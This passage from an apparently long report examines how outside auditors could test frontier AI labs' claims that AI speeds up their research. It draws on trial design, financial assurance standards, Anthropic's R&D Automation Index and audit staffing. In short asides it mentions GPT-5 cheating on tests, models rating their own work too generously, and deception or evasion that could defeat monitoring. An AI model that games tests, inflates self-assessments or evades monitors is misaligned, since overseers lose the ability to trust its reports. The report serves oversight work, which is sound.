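Assigning each person to AI or no AI for all their tasks increases the number of tasks required, because the study then also has to average out the differences between people. If each person does ten tasks, and a fifth of the variation in times comes from who does them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to almost 870 tasks per group.

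### Shared control in drug trials

Drug companies run trials of their own products and have an obvious interest in the results. To address this conflict of interest, outsiders control particular steps of the trials.

Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its main question afterwards. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling the first patient. Readers can compare the published outcome with the registered one and see, for example, if a drug company said it would count heart attacks but reported only blood pressure. But somebody has to make that comparison, and a registry can't force anyone to publish. United States law also requires the results of many drug trials to be posted, favourable or not.

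A data monitoring committee controls access to results while a trial is still running. Its members are usually independent doctors and at least one statistician. They can see how many patients have died in each group, while the company's own staff normally can't. They advise the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Because they look at the data several times, an early result has to be much more extreme than a final one to justify stopping.

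Northgate could use a similar committee of perhaps three people. In the second week, Northgate's managers might ask to end the study because the no-AI group was delaying an important model. Only the committee would know whether stopping then would favour the company. It could allow an early stop for an emergency, such as a security incident, and publish its reasons. This kind of experiment rarely puts anyone's health at risk, so the committee would need fewer meetings than in a drug trial.

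### The Meta election study

The drug-trial rules assume that the experimenter can measure the outcome independently, for example by examining patients. In 2020, academics had to work with a company that controlled both the product and the data. Their position was closer to that of an auditor at a frontier lab.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside academics who studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election, and chose 15 more researchers to join them, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In some experiments, people stopped using the platforms for a while or saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. Meta, then called Facebook, promised to register hypotheses in advance and release the study plans with the papers (Facebook, 2020). It also invited Michael Wagner,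 a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and published his verdict in *Science*. Hendrix (2023) later interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the partnership as a model. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission".

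The academics who studied Meta's platforms had the final say on the research design and on how to interpret the results. They took no money from Meta, although the company paid the costs of the study. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and did not let them test newly invented changes to the platforms. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, but they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

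Wagner also told Hendrix that Meta had refused a request for data on which users were connected to each other. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have done an analysis with network data after all, and explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

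Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had expected to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments are easier to analyse, but it also meant that the first headlines were favourable to Meta. Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, then made claims about the results that both Wagner and *Science* thought went too far.

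Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner, quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner's account seems more accurate, because researchers can be free to report any result while the company still decides which questions they can ask.

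Northgate's auditor could use the contract to avoid some of these problems. The auditor should keep the assignments and task times on its own server, so that Northgate can't later refuse to share them. Northgate should provide a list of all the relevant data it holds, instead of only answering questions about it. If there are several studies, the protocol should set the order of publication. Northgate and its auditor should also copy the project's rule that Meta employees outside the research team were not to see the first results until a few weeks before publication.

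Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that the platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the studies, so it is unclear how far their precise estimates apply elsewhere. AI models change even faster, and a lab would replace its models several times in the roughly three years the Meta project took to produce its first papers. An auditor would probably learn more from a small experiment repeated with every major model than from one very large experiment.

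### The companies' objections and some smaller designs

A lab's main reasons to refuse are that it would lose output, its staff wouldn't like working without AI, and the tools may be too deeply embedded in the work to remove.

Withholding coding agents from researchers for an experiment would reduce their output. In its follow-up report on research acceleration, OpenAI says it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Self-reports like these are a poor substitute for an experiment, because the two answers imply different productivity gains. Giving up 40% of headcount implies that the agents make the team at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as productive. In Greenblatt's rough model of labour and compute, giving up 30% of compute implies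 an uplift of only about 1.34 times.

However, an experiment doesn't need to take the agents away for three months. In the study with 310 tasks per group, if AI doubles people's speed, the no-AI tasks take 620 hours instead of 310, so the lab loses about eight weeks of one person's work. That is a small loss for a large company, but it would grow if the auditor wanted to study projects that last for weeks. Longer projects matter a lot for research, so this objection limits which questions the auditor can answer without a large loss of work.

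Staff resistance damages the results as well as morale. A participant in the follow-up told METR that working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because people may accept a few days without AI more easily than several months. The lab should still let people decline before they know which group they will be in.

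The objection about embedded tools is the most serious. A researcher who hasn't written code by hand for a year will be slower without AI than she was in 2024. She may also have to work with code that an agent wrote and no person has read. The experiment would correctly measure how much she depends on AI now, but overstate how much AI has helped her since 2024. Her colleagues would still be using AI, so their faster work would help her even on her no-AI tasks and make AI look less useful than it is.

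Shared computing power can distort the comparison in the other direction. If people with AI start more experiments and take up the lab's chips, people without AI have to wait longer. AI then looks more useful than it would if everyone used it and had to wait. To limit this, the auditor could give each group a fixed share of the chips.

Some smaller designs don't take AI away from participants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

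In the pilot, nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But the pilot covered only one task, and that task had a clear numerical goal, the kind of work where AI tends to be strongest. It also measured only the gain from one model to another. An auditor could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6 on that task. This would track changes in uplift fairly well until the models became so good at the task that they had no room to improve.

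Northgate could also let the auditor randomly choose half of the research staff to receive a new model three weeks before the rest, and compare how quickly the two groups finish their tasks. Nobody would lose a tool they already had, and staff would be doing their normal work. Three weeks may be too short for people to learn what the new model can do, so the experiment would probably underestimate its effect. Another option is to randomize each person's daily budget for agents, which would show whether the last few hundred dollars a day still improve productivity.

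As of early December 2026, no outsider appears to have published an auditor-controlled study of this kind from inside a frontier lab. METR's two trials used open-source developers. The list of evidence from METR's study at Anthropic, which thezvi quotes, includes no experiment. An early-access study would be the easiest to try, because the lab would only have to let the auditor choose which staff get the next model first.

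## What an assurance report on an acceleration figure would certify

A lab won't run an experiment every time it publishes a number, so an auditor also needs a way to check figures the lab has already calculated. Accountants do this by giving *assurance*, an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether a reported figure meets set criteria. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development is a good test case because it is a single percentage with a definition.

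### How a financial audit reaches an opinion

A financial auditor starts from criteria, the written rules for calculating the figures. Accounting standards specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. Without such rules, two accountants could record the same sale in different years and neither would be wrong.

The auditor then sets materiality, the size of error that could change a reader's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, so if a bicycle maker reports $40 million, the auditor looks for errors that add up to $2 million or more.

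The next step is risk assessment, in which the auditor works out where errors of that size could arise. For example, managers whose bonuses depend on annual sales have a reason to record January's sales in December, so the auditor checks December invoices more closely than rent payments.

An auditor doesn't read every invoice. Suppose the company reports $300 million in sales, and the auditor tests a random sample worth $10 million and finds the prices too high by a total of $50,000, or 0.5%. At that rate, the error across all sales would be $1.5 million. This is below the $2 million limit, but another sample could easily have given a higher number, so the auditor would test more invoices or ask the company to correct its accounts.

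Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. If the company refuses to correct a material error, the auditor says so in the opinion. If the company withholds important evidence, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, which investors usually take as a serious warning.

### From money to emissions

The same steps work for other figures that have clear criteria and good records. For example, a delivery company can calculate the carbon dioxide from its trucks by multiplying the litres of diesel they burned by about 2.7 kilograms per litre. An auditor can check the litres against fuel invoices and the factor against official tables, and search for trucks missing from the company's list.

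The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main international standards for assurance work. ISAE 3000 is its general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results. Ciferi, a website for auditors, gives carbon footprints and customer satisfaction surveys as examples of what the standard covers. ISAE 3410 adds rules for greenhouse gas statements.

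ISSA 5000 is a newer standard for sustainability reports, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that it also covers greenhouse gas emissions. It replaces ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An auditor checking a research speed figure would probably work under ISAE 3000, since the figure has little to do with sustainability, but could borrow a lot from ISSA 5000.

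### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can give limited or reasonable assurance. *ISSA 5000 BULLETIN 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of accountants (ICPAK), explains that limited assurance involves less checking and leads to a negatively worded conclusion, while reasonable assurance involves more checking and leads to a positively worded one. For Anthropic's figure, the two conclusions might read as follows.

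| Level | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Limited | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 26% figure does not follow the index criteria in all material respects. |
| Reasonable | In our opinion, the 26% figure follows the index criteria in all material respects. |

The negative wording is weaker than it may sound, because an auditor who checks less will notice fewer problems. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the team behind the index, check its arithmetic and read a few dozen ratings. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to re-rate a large sample.

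Ciferi notes that ISSA 5000 also requires a different risk assessment at each level, by disclosure for limited assurance and by assertion for reasonable assurance. Here the disclosure is the 26% as a whole. The assertions behind it include that the list of work is complete, that all of it took place in August, and that each item has the right rating. An auditor who considers these separately is more likely to notice that, say, one research team is missing from the list.

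Limited assurance costs less than reasonable assurance, and regulators have mostly settled for it. European Union law requires limited assurance for the sustainability reports of large companies and originally provided for a later move to reasonable assurance. According to Ciferi, the Omnibus I directive of February 2026 removed that move, so limited assurance remains the requirement indefinitely. The European Commission has been developing a legal act to adopt standards for this work, which the IAASB says will build on ISSA 5000. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) points out, however, that most investors are used to audited financial statements and may expect the same level of confidence elsewhere.

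### Whether assurance improves the figures

It is hard to tell whether assurance makes sustainability figures more accurate. Companies that buy it voluntarily probably already kept better records, so their figures would look better than other companies' even if the auditors did nothing. Counting corrections doesn't solve this, since a company may correct more old figures because a good auditor found the mistakes.

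In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published a randomised experiment that avoided the selection problem. It covered pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants went on to pollute less.

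The Gujarat auditors measured pollution themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about assurance on company figures. Still, it suggests that outside checks can make figures much more accurate, and that they can be nearly useless when the auditors have bad incentives.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published the 26% in September 2026 as part of a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and rated how much of the work Claude had done. The rating scale came from Epoch AI, which had designed it for the sixty-odd kinds of task in its catalogue of AI research.

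| Level | Role of AI | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | None, marginal, or helping with parts of a task | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | At least 64% |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does everything with little or no human involvement | None |

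Anthropic reported that over 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level, so the share at "collaborates" (level 3) is that total minus the 26% at "leads". Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, as if the 90% did not include the 26%.

In February the share at level 4 had been below 1%. A rise this fast makes the choice of rater important, and Anthropic had its own models do the rating. A model might rate work in its own style too generously, or accept an agent's favourable summary of a job that a person later had to redo. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

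The scale leaves a lot to judgement. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to find better ways to evaluate tasks. It rated each kind of task only once, for AI in general. To turn such ratings into a percentage of one company's work, someone must decide how to divide the work into items and how much weight to give each one.

### The criteria an auditor would need

Before checking the 26%, an auditor would need written answers to at least the questions below. The rules are only examples, and other reasonable rules could give quite different percentages.

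| Question | Possible rule | How a different rule could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| What is one item of work? | Work with its own goal, such as one experiment or one bug fix | Splitting an agent's job into ten items raises Claude's share |
| Which items count? | Everything research and engineering staff worked on that month, including abandoned work | Leaving out failures hides agents' wasted work |
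| How much does an item count? | The hours a skilled person would need without AI | Counting items equally gives small chores too much weight |
| What is "most of the task"? | More than half of those hours, with no major rewrite by a person | A looser rule moves items from level 3 to level 4 |
| What is a "high-level request"? | It states the goal but not the steps | A person's detailed plan could count as a mere request |
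| What if the records are unclear? | Rate the item at level 3 or below and publish how many there were | Leaving the choice to the rater invites optimism |
| Who rates? | The same model version, with the same instructions, for every month compared | A more generous new rater looks like growth |

The weights can matter more than anything else. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 items. Those 26 would each take a person one hour, and the other 74 would each take five hours. Claude leads 26% of the items but only 26/(26 + 370), or about 7%, of the work measured in hours.

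The auditor and the company should agree on how large an error would be material before anyone re-rates an item. Five points seems a reasonable limit, since an error of one point would hardly affect how anyone sees Anthropic, but an error of ten probably would.

### Looking for numbers that don't fit

During the risk assessment, auditors often compare related figures to see whether they make sense together. Two figures Anthropic published can be compared this way. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that a monitoring system checked over a billion agent decisions that month. That comes to about one decision per agent every 80 seconds, which seems plausible for agents that write code and wait for it to run.

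A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, according to Mint, and Business Today puts this at one or two per thousand transcripts. Anthropic's agents must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, or two to five per transcript, which is surprisingly few for agents that work on long tasks. The two systems may simply cover different agents, or Anthropic might save one long job as many short transcripts. An auditor would still ask about this, because an index that counts fragments as separate items of work would give long agent jobs too much weight.

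### Re-rating a sample of 400

The auditor would next draw items at random from a list of all the work done in August. Slack shouldn't be the only source for this list, because people may write excitedly about an agent's success and say nothing about a routine afternoon of debugging. The auditor could add work from the code repository, the experiment logs and the project calendar, and check whether each team appears in rough proportion to its size.

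Experienced researchers who work for the auditor would then rate 400 items without seeing Claude's ratings. Suppose they put 88 of them, or 22%, at the "leads" level. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 400) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 points, so the auditor's method would give between 18% and 26% for the whole month. Anthropic's figure is at the very edge of this range, and the auditor couldn't confidently call it wrong.

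Comparing the two sets of ratings item by item gives a clearer answer. Suppose Claude had put 104 of the same 400 items, exactly 26%, at level 4 or above. The auditor's raters moved 24 of these down and moved 8 others up, a net change of 16 items, or 4 points. The margin of error for this difference is

1.96 × √(24 + 8 − 16²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.027

The auditor can therefore say that Claude's ratings were 1.3 to 6.7 points too high. The range is narrower because an unusual batch of items affects both sets of ratings in the same way.

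With materiality at 5 points, the best estimate of the error is below the limit, but the true error could be above it. The auditor therefore couldn't give reasonable assurance yet, and even under limited assurance would have to investigate further. If the pattern held, rating about 3,000 items would shrink the margin to 1 point. At 15 minutes per item, that would take each rater 750 hours instead of 100. Correcting the figure to 22% would take Anthropic much less work.

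All of this assumes that the human raters are right, so the auditor should have two people rate every item separately. If each puts 22% of the items at level 4, they would agree by chance on about 66% of all items (0.22² + 0.78² ≈ 0.66). If they actually agreed on 80%, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be only (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.4. With agreement that low, a gap of 4 points between Claude and the auditor might only mean that the auditor reads "most of the task" more strictly. The auditor should then ask for a clearer definition before giving any conclusion.

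The auditor should also re-rate a sample from February. Anthropic's most striking claim is the rise from below 1% to 26%, and an error that affected only one of the two months would distort it.

Some of Anthropic's other figures would be easier to assure. The company said about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July went to safety work. An auditor could recalculate this from the computing cluster's job records, although someone would still have to define "safety work". The auditor should choose the week, or use the whole quarter, since a company could pick a week with a large safety experiment.

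### A correct figure that measures the wrong thing

Even reasonable assurance would certify only that Anthropic calculated the 26% by its stated rules. It would not show that the index measures how much AI speeds up research.

*General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI, describes two steps, one from a measurement to the quantity it is supposed to measure and one from that quantity to what people care about. Assurance covers the first step, from Claude's ratings to the share of work at level 4, but not the second, from that share to acceleration. The post adds that a loose connection is often good enough to show that one thing is greater than another, but not by how much. On this view, the index could be decent evidence that Claude does more of the research than in February, but poor evidence of how much faster research has become.

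Suppose the 26% did measure hours, and Claude's part no longer took any human time. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up would then be at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times. If supervising Claude takes as long as doing the work by hand, there is no speed-up. The work at level 3 could add a lot or very little, because the scale records who did the work, not how long it took. So the index can't confirm or refute METR's estimate that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled.

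The index could also rise while research slowed down. If Anthropic's agents began writing thousands of internal reports that nobody reads, Claude would lead a larger share of the work, but the reports would contribute nothing to the next model.

There is much more agreement on how to calculate emissions figures, though they can mislead too. Most companies use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which two nonprofits developed around 2000 with companies and environmental groups. It sets out which emissions belong to a company, how to convert methane and other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent, and when to recalculate the base year after a merger. The result is in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever company emits it.

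Research speed has no such protocol and no natural unit. OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on Epoch AI's work but produced figures that can't be compared. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI used Epoch AI's six phases of research to sort the activity of its coding agents. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its total work AI does. OpenAI's figures therefore show what its agents spend their time on, but not what share of the company's research they perform.

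A protocol for measuring research speed could specify a base period, a set of benchmarks, an assumption about their difficulty, and rules for replacing benchmarks that models have mastered. METR's estimate for Anthropic was very sensitive to the assumption about difficulty, so using the same one for every lab would make their figures much easier to compare. But if that assumption were wrong, an auditor could certify a precise but incorrect figure. The protocol should therefore require companies to publish results under several assumptions.

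Despite these limits, assurance on something like Anthropic's index would be useful. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, and a series with fixed rules and an outside check would at least show reliably whether AI's share of the work was rising.

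### Assurance levels for AI companies

Accountants give assurance on a particular statement, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system for auditing whole AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. Some contributors come from groups that would probably carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

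| Level | Length | Evidence relevant to research speed | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Company statements about training, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of training and testing logs, wider interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
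| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs, full accounting of compute, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, the lowest level, and about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

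The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Faster AI research isn't one of them, but an audit could still cover an acceleration claim, because auditors would also check whether a company follows its own safety policies. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for accelerated research, so an auditor checking compliance with it would have to examine how fast the research is going.

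The automation index would fit AAL-2 fairly well. The auditor needs work records, interviews and the right to repeat a sample of the company's ratings, and AAL-2 audits already involve repeating a sample of the company's own model evaluations. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic comes closest to this level among existing work on research speed, although METR didn't rerun any of the company's tests.

A claim that a lab's models are improving twice as fast needs stronger evidence if it depends on algorithmic efficiency. An AAL-2 audit can't rule out hidden training runs, which would distort that figure. Brundage and colleagues say that claims about compute will probably have to be taken on trust at the lower levels, because accounting for all of a company's compute is technically difficult. An auditor would therefore need AAL-3 to certify the speedup claim if the company might be cheating.

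Two of their other recommendations would change the usual accounting approach. They want auditors to be able to define the metrics themselves instead of only validating the company's choice. An auditor could then report hours of work alongside Anthropic's 26%, or add a measure of how long the work took. They also want conclusions to lapse when the underlying facts change. A certified figure for August would stay correct for August, but Claude's share was rising so quickly that the figure would soon be a poor guide to the present. The report should therefore state when it expires, perhaps when the company next releases a major model internally.

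## Staffing an audit of machine learning research

Auditors who re-rate a sample of a lab's work have to understand it well enough to disagree with the people who did it. Few people outside the labs can do this, and evaluators and government institutes compete with the labs to hire them.

### Judging one agent's contribution

Northgate's records might show that an AI agent changed the learning-rate schedule of a large training run. This schedule controls how much the model's weights change at each stage of training. The run ended with a prediction error 0.5% lower than the previous run's, and Northgate counts the change as an important contribution by AI.

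A general auditor could confirm that the agent wrote the change, that the run used it, and that the error fell by 0.5%, but might dismiss so small a reduction as immaterial. Prediction error falls very slowly as labs add compute. In a 2020 study at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that it was roughly proportional to compute^−0.05. By that rule, Northgate would have needed about 1.1 times the compute (0.995^−20) to get the same improvement without the new schedule. On a $1 billion run, the change would be worth roughly $100 million.

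A machine learning researcher would also ask whether the improvement is real. Two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights end with slightly different errors. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.3%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42%. A useless change would then seem to cut the error by at least 0.5% about one time in eight. The researcher would want to see the schedule tested several times on smaller models.

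An improvement can be real and valuable but still routine. Engineers try many training schedules before a large run, and an agent that only tests schedules from someone else's list does little more than a simple script could. An agent that finds an odd pattern in old runs and proposes a schedule nobody had considered contributes much more. The auditor therefore has to find out where the idea came from and what the engineers would have done without the agent.

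An audit also needs skills that machine learning researchers often lack. Someone trained in causal inference has to work out whether progress came from the AI agents or from chips that arrived in the same month. A data engineer has to search millions of lines of code and job records and notice gaps, such as a missing month. An interviewer has to get people to talk about failed projects without suggesting the answers. A forensic accountant has to match cloud bills to training runs and spot any cluster that appears only in the bills.

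The nonprofit METR is looking for a similar mix of skills for its investigations of AI incidents. In its August 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR asks for people who have investigated severe security breaches, know how labs train frontier models, and can write findings that hold up to scrutiny. They would spend up to several weeks at a time inside a lab, probably with one to four colleagues. Experience with official accident investigations is a bonus.

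### Who is available, and what they earn

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators. All three bodies also have other work, such as testing whether models can help with cyberattacks.

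| Employer | Post and date | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Technical staff, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 a year |
| CAISI | Ceiling for most federal salaries, 2025 | $195,200 a year |
| EU AI Office | Technology specialists on contract, 2024 | From roughly €4,000 a month, before allowances |
| METR | Technical staff, March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 a year |
| METR | Cyberforensics, August 2026 | $402,048 to $578,583 a year |
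| Anthropic | AI engineers in London, August 2025 | Reportedly up to £340,000 a year |

AISI's top salary is about 43% of the highest reported for Anthropic's London engineers. The Anthropic figure comes from City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*, and the March salary range comes from METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). Labs also give their staff shares. In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million of shares from each person who had been there at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

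METR competes better on salary than the governments do. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and its *Careers* page now describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. As a nonprofit, it can't offer shares. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

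If an auditor costs $600,000 a year including overheads, teams of five at each of four labs would cost $12 million a year, which would not be a big obstacle. Finding 20 suitable people who don't already work for a lab or an existing evaluator would be harder.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. This is partly right, since people will train for a job only if the job exists. Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, so evaluators can expand quickly when there is demand.

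But the groups on such lists are more connected than they seem. METR works with AISI, receives money from it, and advises the EU AI Office under contract. Its technical staff include Ajeya Cotra, Megan Kinniment, Tom Cunningham and Ryan Greenblatt, who have written much of the public analysis of AI research speed. A government that wanted a second opinion on METR's estimate for Anthropic would have trouble finding experts who don't work at or with METR.

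### Can six people audit a frontier lab?

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six members. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomes the arrangement but considers it a pilot. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports, and to leave some things unreviewed. In his experience of security audits, two people find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

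Krell is right about the volume. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 208 people working full time. However, one person could read a random sample of 400 in a week and estimate how often agents had needed human help, to within about 5 percentage points. That margin would be nearly the same if there were a million transcripts. But the sample would almost certainly miss a single transcript that somebody wanted to hide.

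A small team can therefore measure something common or check an argument, but it can't promise that nothing is missing. METR's acceleration study took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR had already found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey in its May review, with far less access.

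Repeated audits would need more people than a single study. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing during training instead of just before a release. An auditor who wants to catch a change in research speed early has a similar reason to stay all year.

### Hiring, borrowing and sharing experts

AISI raises pay by adding an allowance for technical skills to the normal civil service salary. In its 2025 adverts, the most senior technical post had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The allowance helped AISI recruit people such as Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A bigger allowance would presumably attract more such people, although a ministry may struggle to justify paying a young engineer more than the official in charge.

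Secondments let a government borrow people it couldn't afford to hire. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, extendable to four, and can keep paying part of the salary. Companies, including AI labs, can't lend staff this way, though a lab's employee would be a poor choice to audit that lab anyway.

Former lab employees know what a normal training run looks like and where researchers keep their unofficial notes. They may also be loyal to old colleagues, or angry with them. A cooling-off period reduces this problem. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for lab audits could make researchers wait a year before auditing a former employer.

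Knowledge of a lab can go out of date in a year, though. Someone who left Anthropic in mid-2025 has never worked with the agents that now write most of its code. Former staff could instead spend that year teaching other auditors how labs organise their records, without judging their old company or revealing its secrets. They could also audit a different lab, but that lab would have to trust them not to take its methods back to their old colleagues.

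Training new people avoids these conflicts but takes time. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the nonprofit hired researchers from top PhD programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors. An audit can also take good researchers away from other work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its future as an auditor depends partly on whether it can find enough staff without neglecting the science of evaluation.

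Academics could help most with statistics, survey design and disputed judgements. They rarely have the compute for frontier-scale training, so a professor may know the theory of learning-rate schedules but not how often a large run fails in its third week. A panel of five academics could rate the importance of 50 contributions, using descriptions that don't reveal whether a person or an agent made each one. Northgate would worry about showing its methods to five more people, so the panel should work in the secure data room.

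Governments could also share a team. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that when the US institute signed agreements with the two companies in August 2024, it planned to give them feedback together with its British counterpart. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed on the results. With a shared team, governments would not each have to recruit the same few specialists. But research records are more sensitive than test results, and the US government may not want even allied officials to see how American labs train their models.

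### AI tools that read the records

AI tools can sort records that a small team has no time to read. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how AI reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of the model cheating on tests. METR's new investigators will build similar tools, because a single incident can involve tens of thousands of actions.

It is hard to know how often such tools are wrong. In a small study of coding agents, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long experienced engineers would have needed to do the work in a set of transcripts without AI. The transcripts came from only seven METR staff, and METR had only 34 cases with known answers to check the estimates against. If a tool that sorts contributions into "important" and "routine" got 30 out of 34 test cases right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 95%. To narrow that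 range, an auditor would still need experts to judge hundreds of cases.

Using the audited company's own model creates further problems. In the acceleration study, METR used Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis. This avoided giving Anthropic's records to a competitor, as using an OpenAI model would have done. If Claude writes a program to calculate a growth rate, a person can read the program and rerun it. But if Claude judges whether its own contribution to a training run was important, the auditor's result could have the same bias as Anthropic's automation index, and no simple calculation could check it. A company that hosts the model could also read the auditor's questions and learn which records look suspicious.

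An auditor could avoid some of this by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on separate machines inside the data room. The model may be less capable than the lab's best, so the auditor could test it by planting known errors in a copy of the records and counting how many it finds. The auditor should also have people check the model's most important judgements.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

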